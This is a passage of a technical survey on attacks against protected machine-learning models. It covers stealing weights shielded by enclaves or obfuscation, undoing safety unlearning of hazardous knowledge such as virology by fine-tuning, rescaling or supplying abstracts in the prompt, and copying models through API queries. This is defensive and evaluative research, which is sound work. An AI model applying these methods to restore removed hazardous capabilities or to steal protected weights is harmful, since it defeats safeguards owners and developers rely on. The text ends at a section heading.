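Zhang and colleagues attacked one published design from each of five families, using three image classifiers and four image datasets. The attacker downloads a public model with the same architecture and overwrites its weights with the private model's exposed ones. The public weights stay in place wherever the enclave hides the private ones. The attacker then trains this hybrid on the private model's answers to queries, using only the labels it returns. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the private training set.

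As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues also attacked a model kept entirely inside the enclave. This attacker had the same public model and the same answers, but no exposed weights to copy. Any improvement over the baseline therefore comes from the exposed weights. The table gives the results for one case, a ResNet-18 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, and the average over all twelve cases.

| What the enclave holds (design) | Copy's accuracy, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | Multiple of the baseline | Average multiple, all cases |
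|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 5.3 | 4.28 |
| The last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.1% | 4.5 | 3.92 |
| The first four layers (Serdab) | 78.0% | 5.1 | 4.03 |
| The largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.8% | 4.9 | 3.91 |
| A random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 79.3% | 5.1 | 3.76 |
| Only the ReLU steps, with the exposed weights in disguise (ShadowNet) | 78.5% | 5.1 | 4.28 |
| The whole model | 15.4% | 1.0 | 1.00 |

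Against Serdab, the attacker's copy scored 78.0%, or 5.1 times the baseline of 15.4%. An attacker with every weight would have scored 81.6%, so the recovery ratio is 96%. The paper's summary gives a range of 3.76 to 3.92 times the baseline, but this leaves out Serdab and ShadowNet, the two designs that protected least on average. ShadowNet did no better than exposing everything, because Zhang and colleagues could use the public model to undo the disguise on 95% of its weights. Li and colleagues found much the same in their longer study, where the five designs averaged from 3.85 to 4.56 times the baseline, compared with 4.57 for no shielding.

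The multiples depend on the small number of queries. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker had fewer than 500 answers, or under five per class. Training a public model on so little unsurprisingly produced a poor copy. More queries would raise the baseline and shrink the multiples, but they wouldn't make the copies that used exposed weights less accurate. An attacker could also use those copies to infer whether a given picture had been in the private training set, and was right 58% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

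Shielding more layers reduces the attack to the baseline only when the enclave holds most of the computation, on average 82% if the owner shields from the top layer down and 95% if from the bottom up. If enclaves are 30 times slower, shielding 82% of the computation saves only about a sixth of the time that full shielding would take. The right amount is also hard to predict. For AlexNet, shielding the top 39% was enough on two of the datasets, but the other two required shielding the whole network.

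### Why withheld bottom layers failed here

Serdab's failure seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that withholding just the first layer of Llama2-7B reduced their attack to guessing. The most likely explanation is that the attackers started from different weights. Huang and colleagues' attacker had to learn a whole layer from random numbers, while the attacker against Serdab started with the public layers that had been fine-tuned to make the private ones, and only had to make up for the changes from fine-tuning.

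Together, the exposed weights and the public model supply nearly everything an attacker needs, because the exposed layers carry most of what the private training added and the public layers are close enough to the withheld ones to work with them. The public model was not enough by itself, since the baseline attacker also had it and scored 15.4%. The exposed weights had seemed safe to release when considered without the public model. According to Li and colleagues, earlier designers had retrained the missing parts of their own schemes without a pre-trained model and found that the copies were about as poor as black-box ones.

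A related public model also changes which layers are worth withholding. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the last layer was by far the easiest to replace. Against Zhang and colleagues' attacker, in seven of the twelve cases, withholding only the last layer lowered the copy's accuracy more than withholding the first four. Three of the five exceptions were on AlexNet, where four layers are half the network. A classifier's last layer sorts inputs into the owner's own classes, so the public model's last layer, which was trained on different classes, is probably not a useful replacement. The first layers detect general features such as edges, which need little change during fine-tuning.

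The two sets of experiments also differ in that one used image classifiers with a single narrow task, while the other used language models that had to answer questions, write code and solve maths problems. Neither group ran the decisive experiment, which would be to fine-tune a language model, withhold its first layer and fill the gap from the base checkpoint. Until someone does, an owner who fine-tuned a public model has no good reason to expect the protection that Huang and colleagues measured.

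### Fixing the public part first

Zhang and colleagues attribute all five failures to the owner fine-tuning the whole model before deciding what to hide. By then, private training has changed every layer, so whatever the owner exposes contains part of Δ. In their alternative, TEESlice, the owner decides what to expose before any private training.

TEESlice starts with a public model, called the backbone, and never changes its weights. The owner adds small layers, called slices, that carry information between nearby layers of the backbone. Only the slices are trained on the private data. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds. The owner begins with many slices, then repeatedly removes the least important ones and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary fine-tuned model's. The remaining slices go into the enclave along with the backbone's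 non-linear steps, and the graphics processor runs the backbone's matrix multiplications.

The hidden states that pass between the two also need protection. If the graphics processor could see what goes into and comes out of a slice, an adversary could solve for the slice from its inputs and outputs. TEESlice therefore adds a random vector r to each hidden state h before sending it out. The backbone layer g is linear, so the enclave can remove the effect afterwards:

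g(h + r) − g(r) = g(h)

If g triples its input, h is 5 and r is 100, the graphics processor sees 105 and returns 315. The enclave subtracts 300, which it worked out in advance, and gets 15. (The real calculation uses whole numbers and remainders, so that h + r reveals nothing about h.)

In the attack on TEESlice, the copy of the ResNet-18 scored 10.9% on CIFAR-100, below the baseline of 15.4%. Across all twelve cases, the copies' scores averaged 1.23 times the baseline and ranged from 0.7 to 2.1 times. These differences probably come from the starting models, since TEESlice always used a ResNet-18 as its backbone, even when the baseline attacker had to start from a different network. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between attacking TEESlice and attacking a fully shielded model, even when the attacker could make up to 30,000 queries.

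This order makes the result much less dependent on such experiments. The exposed weights are identical to a file that anyone can download, so no analysis of them can reveal anything about the private data. An adversary does learn which backbone the owner used. They can also still copy the model through its answers, which TEESlice does not try to prevent.

Freezing a public model can reduce accuracy, as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found with their text classifiers. An earlier enclave design, eNNclave, also froze the lower layers and hid only the last, and Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy loss of 34%. TEESlice avoids most of this loss because its slices can adjust the computation throughout the network. It lost 0.34% on average, excluding AlexNet, where it did better than the original because its backbone was a stronger network. Only about 5% of the computation ran in the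 enclave. On a desktop computer, TEESlice ran 6 to 47 times as fast as a fully shielded model, but 1.4 to 12 times slower than an unprotected one.

LoRA adapters are natural slices for language models because training them leaves the original weights unchanged, and Li and colleagues used them to extend TEESlice to language models. The drawback is that every adapter needs its own exchange between the enclave and the graphics processor. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting delay excessive and proposes shielding only the adapters that matter most to a thief. The other adapters, which also contain the results of private training, are then exposed, which was the original difficulty.

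### Four ways to disguise a matrix

Other designers disguise all the large matrices before exposing them. In their designs, a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix W, and each column of W holds the weights of one unit. The enclave gives the graphics processor a disguised version of W, the processor multiplies X by it, and the enclave recovers XW from the result.

The enclave could disguise W perfectly by adding a matrix R of random numbers to it, then subtracting XR from the result. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the enclave could just compute XW itself. A useful disguise must take much less computation to undo than the multiplication it protects, which means that it must have some simple structure. The attackers used that structure in every case below.

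Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that the main published schemes use only four kinds of disguise, which they call obfuscation primitives.

| Disguise | What the owner does to W | How the enclave undoes it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Shuffles the columns | Puts the outputs back in order | The length and direction of every column |
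| Scaling | Multiplies each column by its own secret number | Divides each output by that number | The direction of every column |
| Sparse mask | Changes a small share of the entries | Subtracts the effect of those entries | Nearly all the entries |
| Low-rank mask | Adds to every column a mixture of the same few secret vectors | Subtracts two thin matrix products | The part of each column perpendicular to those vectors |

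An adversary needs something to compare the exposed columns with, and the base checkpoint provides it. Suppose the private columns are (4, 3) and (0, 5). The owner swaps them, doubles one and halves the other, and exposes (0, 10) and (2, 1.5). The matching columns in the base checkpoint are (4.1, 2.9) and (0.2, 5). The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions agree. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The exposed column (2, 1.5) has a cosine of 0.9996 with the first base column and 0.63 with the second, so it clearly matches the first. Its length is 2.5, while the base column's is 5.02. Stretching it to the base column's length gives (4.02, 3.01), which is closer to the private column (4, 3) than the base column was.

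*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in ArrowMatch, an attack on five schemes built on shuffling and scaling. ArrowMatch matches columns by direction to undo the shuffle, then uses a small set of the private model's answers to fit the columns' lengths. The attack works only if a column's direction survives both the disguise and the fine-tuning, as it does in these schemes.

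### Hiding the directions

Wang, Dong and colleagues proposed a defence against their own attack. ArrowCloak adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to every column before shuffling:

exposed column = p · w + q · v

Here w is the private column, and p and q are secret numbers chosen separately for each column. The extra term changes each column's direction, so comparing directions with the base checkpoint no longer works. Undoing the change takes little computation, because the enclave has to multiply X by only one vector. ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than an attack on a fully shielded model did.

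The same year, *LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues) proposed hiding the weights under a low-rank mask. It reports that copies reached 0.94 times the baseline accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times under earlier schemes. The protected model took on average 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one, compared with 112 times as long when everything was shielded. On these figures, low-rank masks seemed to give nearly full protection with a small slowdown.

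### Noise that repeats

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues studied TransLinkGuard, a scheme that shuffles a language model's weights, and found a weakness unrelated to base checkpoints. The scheme's enclave has to shuffle some hidden states to match the weights while keeping the shuffle secret. It therefore adds random noise to the hidden states first, much as TEESlice does, and subtracts the noise's effect from the result.

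Computing that effect for fresh noise takes a full matrix multiplication inside the enclave. For Llama 3 8B, Saini and colleagues measured over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. It is more practical to prepare a few noise vectors and their effects in advance, then mix them in random proportions each time. With ten prepared vectors, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer.

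The random-looking noise mixtures all lie in a ten-dimensional space, while the hidden state at that point has 14,336 dimensions. An attacker who controls the computer can have the enclave process a vector of zeros, which comes back as pure noise. Ten such outputs determine the whole space. The attacker can then remove the noise from any output and see where the shuffle puts each entry. The attack always worked with ten outputs and failed completely with fewer. Preparing more noise vectors only made the attack take proportionally longer.

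Recovering one layer's secrets took about six minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. At that rate, all 32 layers of the smaller model would take a little over three hours. The disguised weights were already exposed, so undoing the shuffle gave an exact copy. The copy scored 82.34% on school maths problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version.

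This attack works even if the owner trained the model from scratch and published nothing related to it. Its weak point is that it assumes the noise is precomputed. Saini and colleagues, who attacked a simulation of TransLinkGuard, argue that a large model would need precomputed noise to run at a usable speed. In their tests, using fresh noise increased the wait for the first token from 3.6 seconds to 187 seconds. An owner who accepted that delay would be safe from the attack. TEESlice also depends on fresh noise, because its protection of hidden states requires a random vector that the enclave never reuses.

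### One mask shared by every column

About a year after ArrowCloak appeared, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) broke it with an attack called ArrowRevelio. The attack uses only the exposed weights and the base checkpoint, and needs no queries or training data.

ArrowCloak hides the direction of each column by adding a multiple of the same vector v to it. Suppose v is (0, 0, 1), and the private columns are (4, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 2). Adding 7v to the first and subtracting 3v from the second gives (4, 3, 8) and (0, 5, −1). This changes the columns' directions but leaves their first two entries the same. An attacker who knows v can therefore ignore the third entry and match the columns on the first two.

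In a real matrix, v can point in any direction, but singular value decomposition finds it easily. The vector v is a random mixture of the private columns, which makes it long, and it appears in every exposed column, so it accounts for far more of the variation among the columns than anything else does. In three models, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees off. ArrowRevelio removes this direction from both the exposed and the base columns, matches what is left, and then estimates how much of v to subtract from each column.

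Liu and colleagues tested the attack on six combinations of model and task, and it matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns. The rebuilt text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the private model on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack took under 12 seconds on BERT. Two rebuilt image generators produced the same main subject as the private models from the same prompt, but the details differed.

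The attack needs a public model that the private one descends from, and another model with the same architecture isn't enough. With the exact checkpoint from which the private GPT-2 had started, the attack matched every column. With a GPT-2 trained independently, it matched 0.09% of them, and the rebuilt classifier was right 52% of the time on a two-way choice. An attacker who doesn't know which public model was used can test each candidate by measuring how much closer each column's best match is than its second best. The average gap in cosine similarity was 0.80 with the right checkpoint and 0.009 with the unrelated model.

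Wang, Dong and colleagues had also offered a mathematical argument for ArrowCloak's security. They described recovering the weights it protects as an instance of learning with errors, the problem of finding a secret from many equations that each contain a small random error. Cryptographers believe that this problem is hard and build encryption on it. Liu and colleagues object that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as learning with errors, the designers would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve learning with errors. They showed only that ArrowCloak can take a similar form, and an easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. For example, no algorithm can solve every equation in whole numbers, but x + 2 = 5 is easy. The quantities in ArrowCloak also depend on one another, whereas the standard problem requires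 independent random ones.

The obvious fix is to use more secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT, masking its columns in a 768-dimensional space.

| Secret vectors in the mask | Columns matched | Agreement with the private model | Enclave's extra arithmetic, compared with running every protected multiplication there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
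| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

More vectors did protect the weights, because the attacker can't separate the mask from the private column in the directions that the mask covers. But agreement fell to the level of guessing only when undoing the mask took as much arithmetic as doing all the multiplications in the enclave, which is also how much the perfect disguise requires.

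The attack becomes unreliable if the mask doesn't stand out from the weights or if removing it leaves too little of each column. A designer could try a fainter mask, but that would also change the columns' directions less, which might let ArrowMatch work again.

### Combining all four disguises

A designer might hope that stacking several disguises would work where each one fails. Zhou and colleagues examined this in September 2026. They proved that any combination of the four, in any order and with any number of repeats, reduces to a single formula:

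exposed matrix = (W + S + L) · D · Π

S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D a scaling and Π a permutation. The proof rearranges these operations. For example, permuting a sparse mask gives another sparse mask, and two permutations in a row are equivalent to one. An attack on the full formula therefore also applies to every scheme that combines these operations, including LoRO, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak.

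Their attack, Collapse, exploits a common precaution. Many enclaves change their secret masks every few rounds so that an attacker can't study one mask for long, but each change exposes the same weights under a different mask. Suppose each column of weights has three entries, and one mask hides the third entry while the next hides the first. The earlier version shows the first two entries and the later one shows the last two, so together they show the whole column. Real masks hide directions instead of entries, and each version is also shuffled and scaled differently, but the same principle applies. With four versions, Collapse can separate the low-rank masks from the weights almost exactly. ArrowRevelio uses only one version, so it has to estimate the hidden part from the base checkpoint.

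The remaining matrix is in an unknown order, with unknown scaling and a few altered entries. Collapse finds the order by comparing directions with the base checkpoint, as ArrowMatch does. It takes the entries that differ most from the base to be the altered ones and replaces them with base weights. It then corrects the remaining errors by training on the private model's answers, using at most 1% as many examples as the private training set had.

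Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Copies made from the full formula were right 90.0% of the time on average. An attacker with all the private weights reached 91.1%, and one with only the base checkpoint and the same examples reached 62.5%. Against LoRO's mask alone, the copies scored 1.45 times the baseline, where LoRO's designers had measured 0.94. (These multiples are lower than Zhang and colleagues' partly because 1% of a large text dataset is several thousand examples, which makes for a much stronger baseline.)

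Training directly on the exposed weights, without undoing the disguise, gave about 40% accuracy, which was worse than starting from the base checkpoint. A designer who ran only that test would have concluded that the schemes worked.

Collapse assumes that the attacker can identify the base checkpoint and collect several versions of the disguise. Zhou and colleagues tested only the disguises, not the complete systems built around them, and ran the main comparison only once for each setting.

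Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, in which each exposed column mixes two or more private columns, so that none points in the direction of a single private column. The rows are mixed as well. Against this disguise, Collapse did no better than the baseline on average, although it reached 1.31 times the baseline on one task. The computational overhead was about the same as ArrowCloak's, but neither was fast in the prototype, which took about 0.9 seconds to run a single layer of BERT. Zhou and colleagues do not call the new disguise secure, because they tested it only against Collapse, which was designed to attack older schemes. ArrowCloak had withstood ArrowMatch, the first attack it was tested against, but failed against the first published attack designed for it.

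## Withholding a capability instead of layers

ByteDance, Kyutai and Mistral could withhold voice cloning by leaving one encoder out of a release, because only that module did the job. A language model's knowledge of a hazardous subject, such as virology or cyberattacks, is stored in weights that the model also uses for everything else. To publish the model without that knowledge, a developer can train it so that the knowledge is stored in a removable part and delete that part before release, or keep the subject out of the training data.

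The adversary in this case already has a working model and doesn't need the deleted part, because any weights that supply the missing skill will do. The adversary may have papers, textbooks or another model's answers to teach the skill with. The important measure is how much fine-tuning it takes to bring the skill back to the level of a model that never lost it.

### Suppressing a skill after training

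Developers more often train the complete model first and suppress the skill afterwards. A common method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, write its training objective as

loss = ‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same state before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, and c and α are constants. Minimising the first term replaces the model's hidden states for hazardous text with a meaningless vector. The second term keeps the hidden states for other text as they were.

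Jin and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, and tested it on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice quiz used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The score fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then fine-tuned the model on 250 million tokens of general instructions, excluding life-science material, and the score rose to 78.3%. Since the fine-tuning data didn't teach the subject, most of the knowledge must have remained in the weights after RMU.

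### Training knowledge into a removable part

In ordinary training, every example can adjust every weight. Gradient routing (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) limits which weights some examples can adjust. When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, a mask sets the gradient to zero outside a chosen region, so only that region learns from the text. The developer later deletes the region.

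Suppose a model computes (a + b)·x, where the weight a will stay and the weight b is removable. Both weights start at zero, and the model is trained on a hazardous example with input 1 and correct answer 1. Ordinary training moves both weights equally and ends with a = b = 0.5, so deleting b leaves half the capability. If a mask blocks the gradient for a, training ends with a = 0 and b = 1, and deleting b removes the whole capability.

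Now suppose a second example of the same kind has no label, so no mask applies. The model already answers it correctly, so the error is zero and a stays at zero. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. It is the main advantage of gradient routing over filtering, where a hazardous document that the filter misses trains the whole model.

Their own relearning tests were small. They removed stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million weights, then retrained it on 64 such stories. When every story was correctly labeled, filtering, which kept the forest stories out of training entirely, resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did no better than RMU once they had corrected for general damage to the model, but it beat filtering when some labels were missing. In a larger test on virology, they used a model with 0.7 billion weights and retrained it on only two examples.

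Shilov, Cloud and colleagues ran a more demanding test in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and routed biology articles to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. After deleting those heads and units, they fine-tuned the model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model with nothing deleted.

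| How the developers removed biology | Steps to relearn it | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient routing, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Relearning after gradient routing therefore took two thirds as much biology text as the original training set contained, while relearning after RMU took about a tenth. Including the other half of the mixture, the longest attacks processed 184 million tokens, about 5% of the training set. Gradient routing also made the model slightly worse in general, by about as much as a 5% cut in training compute would, and this may explain some of the resistance. When Shilov and colleagues compared the gradient-routed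 model with a filtered model that was equally weak on other subjects, the two relearned biology at similar rates in the later stages of relearning.

They also measured absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the weights that remained after deletion had been trained on 144 million unmasked Spanish tokens. Even so, the remaining model was only as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens.

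*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can include or omit each module, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. Across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. When only half the data was labelled, removing the module worked better. The model without the modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. Both figures are high partly because general language skills help with any subject. But the test of relearning used only about half a million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Shilov and colleagues used. Roland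 and colleagues expect a better-equipped adversary to recover at least part of the removed skill.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues tried to achieve the same result in already trained models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Their method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those that are used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while the original experts are trained on ordinary text without the new ones.

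Deleting the new experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its WMDP-Bio score only to 62.9%, which left about two thirds of its margin above random guessing. Jin and colleagues then applied RMU to the remaining model, which lowered the score to 32.4%.

| Model | WMDP-Bio score before fine-tuning | After 250 million tokens of general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU only | 44.1% | 78.3% |
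| REX, fine-tuned with the new experts attached, which are then deleted | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, fine-tuned after the new experts are gone | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The paper's headline result, the rise from 32.4% to 42.8%, describes fine-tuning by the owner, who still has the new experts and can let them absorb any capability that returns. The last row applies to an adversary with the public model. There, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU, as it did in a second model, Intern-S2 (64.3% before RMU and 64.6% after fine-tuning). In these two models, general fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression but not the deletion. Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on biology text, which would presumably restore more.

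The deleted experts also become something worth stealing. Reattaching them to the public model before fine-tuning raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data leaves no such module to steal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

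O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of biology papers. The filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their scores on the hazardous subject, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles a finished model's hidden states on hazardous text.

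The attack still used only about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and took some 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands more, and suggest that good data may be the real obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and quizzes, which include the papers used in the attack, cost over $200,000 to make, and that truly hazardous material may be harder to assemble. This protection depends on how much data an attacker can collect, so it is weak for any subject that public papers cover well.

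Filtering can also remove individual tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless example. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the compute. With whole-document filtering, the equivalent was about a 30th. These fractions reflect how little medicine the models learned in training, not how hard it would be to teach them later. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

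### Supplying the missing information in the prompt

An adversary may be able to get around the missing knowledge by putting it in the prompt, without changing any weights. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about facts they lacked. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in models made with gradient routing.

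Circuit breaking did prevent the models from using the abstracts, so O'Brien and colleagues combined it with filtering. The combination resisted more kinds of attack than either method alone, but none of their defences held when an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. They also point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, which limits how much the model adds.

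### Identical outputs, different relearning speeds

All these relearning figures are step counts under particular training settings. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the settings can matter. It measures information by mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is zero if a model's hidden states reveal nothing about the correct answers. The paper proves that even then, a model may relearn the task in one step, so removing information does not guarantee slow relearning.

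A model with two weights shows why. It computes a·s·x, where s is fixed and a is trainable. The developer releases it with a = 0, so it outputs zero for every input, whatever s is. Suppose the input is 1, the correct answer is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for a is then −s, so one step at learning rate η changes a to η·s and the output to

output after one step = η · s²

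At a learning rate of 0.1, the output moves to 0.1 if s is 1, but only to 0.001 if s is 0.1. The second model looks a hundred times more resistant, but an attacker who raises its learning rate to 0.1 ÷ s², or 10, gets an output of 0.1 again, and every later step matches too.

Rosati and colleagues built a full-size version on top of a language model with 160 million weights. They counted the training steps it took, at a learning rate of 0.1, to reach 70% accuracy at sorting news stories into four topics.

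| Scale s | Median steps to relearn | Learning rate that would match the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 1.6 |
| 0.05 | 51 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 306 | 250 |
| 0.01 | over 500 | 1,000 |

All five releases give identical outputs, and none contains any information about the topics. A tester who kept the learning rate at 0.1 would rank the last release as by far the safest, although changing that setting removes its advantage.

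A developer can make a similar change using the symmetry between a transformer's query and key matrices. Multiplying the query matrix by α and dividing the key matrix by α makes plain gradient descent behave as if the learning rate were α² times lower for the query weights and α² times higher for the key weights. An attacker can't cancel both effects with one shared learning rate, but can use separate rates for the two matrices or rescale them in a single pass before fine-tuning. In a small BERT model that had unlearned two news topics, rescaling cut relearning from 280 steps to 25, though Rosati and colleagues ran this comparison only once.

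They then rescaled O'Brien and colleagues' models and fine-tuned them on WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps.

| Model | α | Median steps to reach 60% on training questions | Final score on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 42.7% |
| Filtered | 1 | 150 | 45.3% |
| Filtered | 8 | 125 | 54.0% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered models' apparent resistance is an artefact of how their weights happen to be scaled. The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. They trained the models only briefly on quiz questions, using far less data than the 305-million-token attack, and tested them on only 100 new questions. Even after rescaling, the filtered model scored six points below the unfiltered one, whose learning they had slowed but never tried to speed up. The slowed model isn't safe either. O'Brien and colleagues had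 trained it until it scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, and rescaling doesn't change its answers.

Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues say more carefully that their result limits what information removal can certify, not how useful it is. A guarantee of slow relearning has to hold for the fastest-relearning version of the model that an attacker can reach. Checking this for *Deep Ignorance* would mean finding the best rescaling and learning rates separately for the filtered and unfiltered models, then repeating the full attack on both.

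## Copying a model through its outputs alone

An adversary who has none of a model's weights can still send it inputs and train another model on the outputs. Ti and colleagues call this function imitation, as opposed to parameter extraction. It is the natural baseline for every other method, because having part of a model is only useful if it gets the adversary further than the outputs alone would.

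### From solving equations to training a copy

Early attacks did recover weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, attacked models on two commercial services, BigML and Amazon, and made use of the confidence scores that came with the answers. For a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, the score is

confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w·x + β)))

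where x is the input and w and β are the weights. Taking the logarithm of confidence ÷ (1 − confidence) undoes the formula and leaves w·x + β. Suppose a model with one input has a confidence of 73.1% at x = 0 and 95.3% at x = 1. The logarithms are about 1 and 3, so β is 1 and w is 2. A model with d inputs takes d + 1 suitable queries. The same algebra recovers a secret final layer, but here nothing lies beneath the layer, so the adversary knows its inputs without holding any weights.

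Decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests, have no such equation. Tramèr and colleagues copied them with a path-finding algorithm, which uses the confidence score to recognise where in the tree an input ended up. They also tried attacks that used only labels, which needed up to 100 times as many queries as solving the equations, according to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017).

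No known method can calculate the weights of a large language model's layers before the last one from its ordinary answers, so adversaries who want the whole model train a copy.

### Copying BERT with nonsense

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, fine-tuned the larger version of BERT on four tasks and treated each model as a black box. Their attacker had no training data for any task. Some queries were random words from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and others were real Wikipedia text. For question answering, the attacker made each "question" by putting a word such as "what" in front of random words from the passage. The attacker then fine-tuned the public BERT on the replies.

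| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original's score | Copy trained on random words | Copy trained on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of a sentence | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | Not reported | 72.7% |

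The passage scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. In the first three rows, the attacker sent as many queries as the original had training examples. The last row used 50 times as many, and its score makes the attack look more successful than it was, because always giving the more common answer scores 62.1%. The copy achieved about three quarters of the original's improvement over that baseline. With 9,427 queries, one for each original training example, it achieved a third. Training on random words failed to converge for this task.

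The copy could learn to judge sentiment from the service's replies to gibberish because it didn't have to learn English from them. The public BERT already represented words and their relations in a useful way. The copy only had to learn what the service did with those representations, and even the reply to a meaningless string of words contains some information about that.

Krishna and colleagues tested this explanation by attacking the passage task with QANet, a network with no such pre-training. QANet scored 79.5 when it trained on the original questions with the service's answers, so it was large enough to learn the task. Its score fell to 58.9 when it trained on Wikipedia-based queries and to 55.9 when it trained on random words. The pre-trained copy lost only 4.5 points with Wikipedia-based queries.

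The attacker and the service began from the same public model, but the quality of the attacker's starting model mattered more than the match. An attacker who started from XLNet, a stronger model with different pre-training, scored 89.2 on the passage task, compared with 86.1 for one who started from BERT. Matching did help an attacker who was restricted to the smaller BERT. On the sentence-implication task, that attacker's copy scored 75.7% when the service also used the smaller version and 72.5% when the service used the larger one. The attacks on disguised enclave weights, by contrast, need the exact checkpoint from which the private model was derived.

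The copies reproduced the original imperfectly. On Wikipedia-based queries of the kind used to train it, the passage copy's agreement with the original was only 59.2, partly because the original's answers to nonsense were fairly arbitrary. Krishna and colleagues trained five versions of the original that differed only in their random seeds. These agreed with one another at 90.4 on real questions, 53.0 on Wikipedia-based ones and 41.2 on random words. Queries on which the five agreed made better training data. On real questions, the copy agreed with the original less than a second model trained on the original data would have.

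### Answers, probabilities and reasoning

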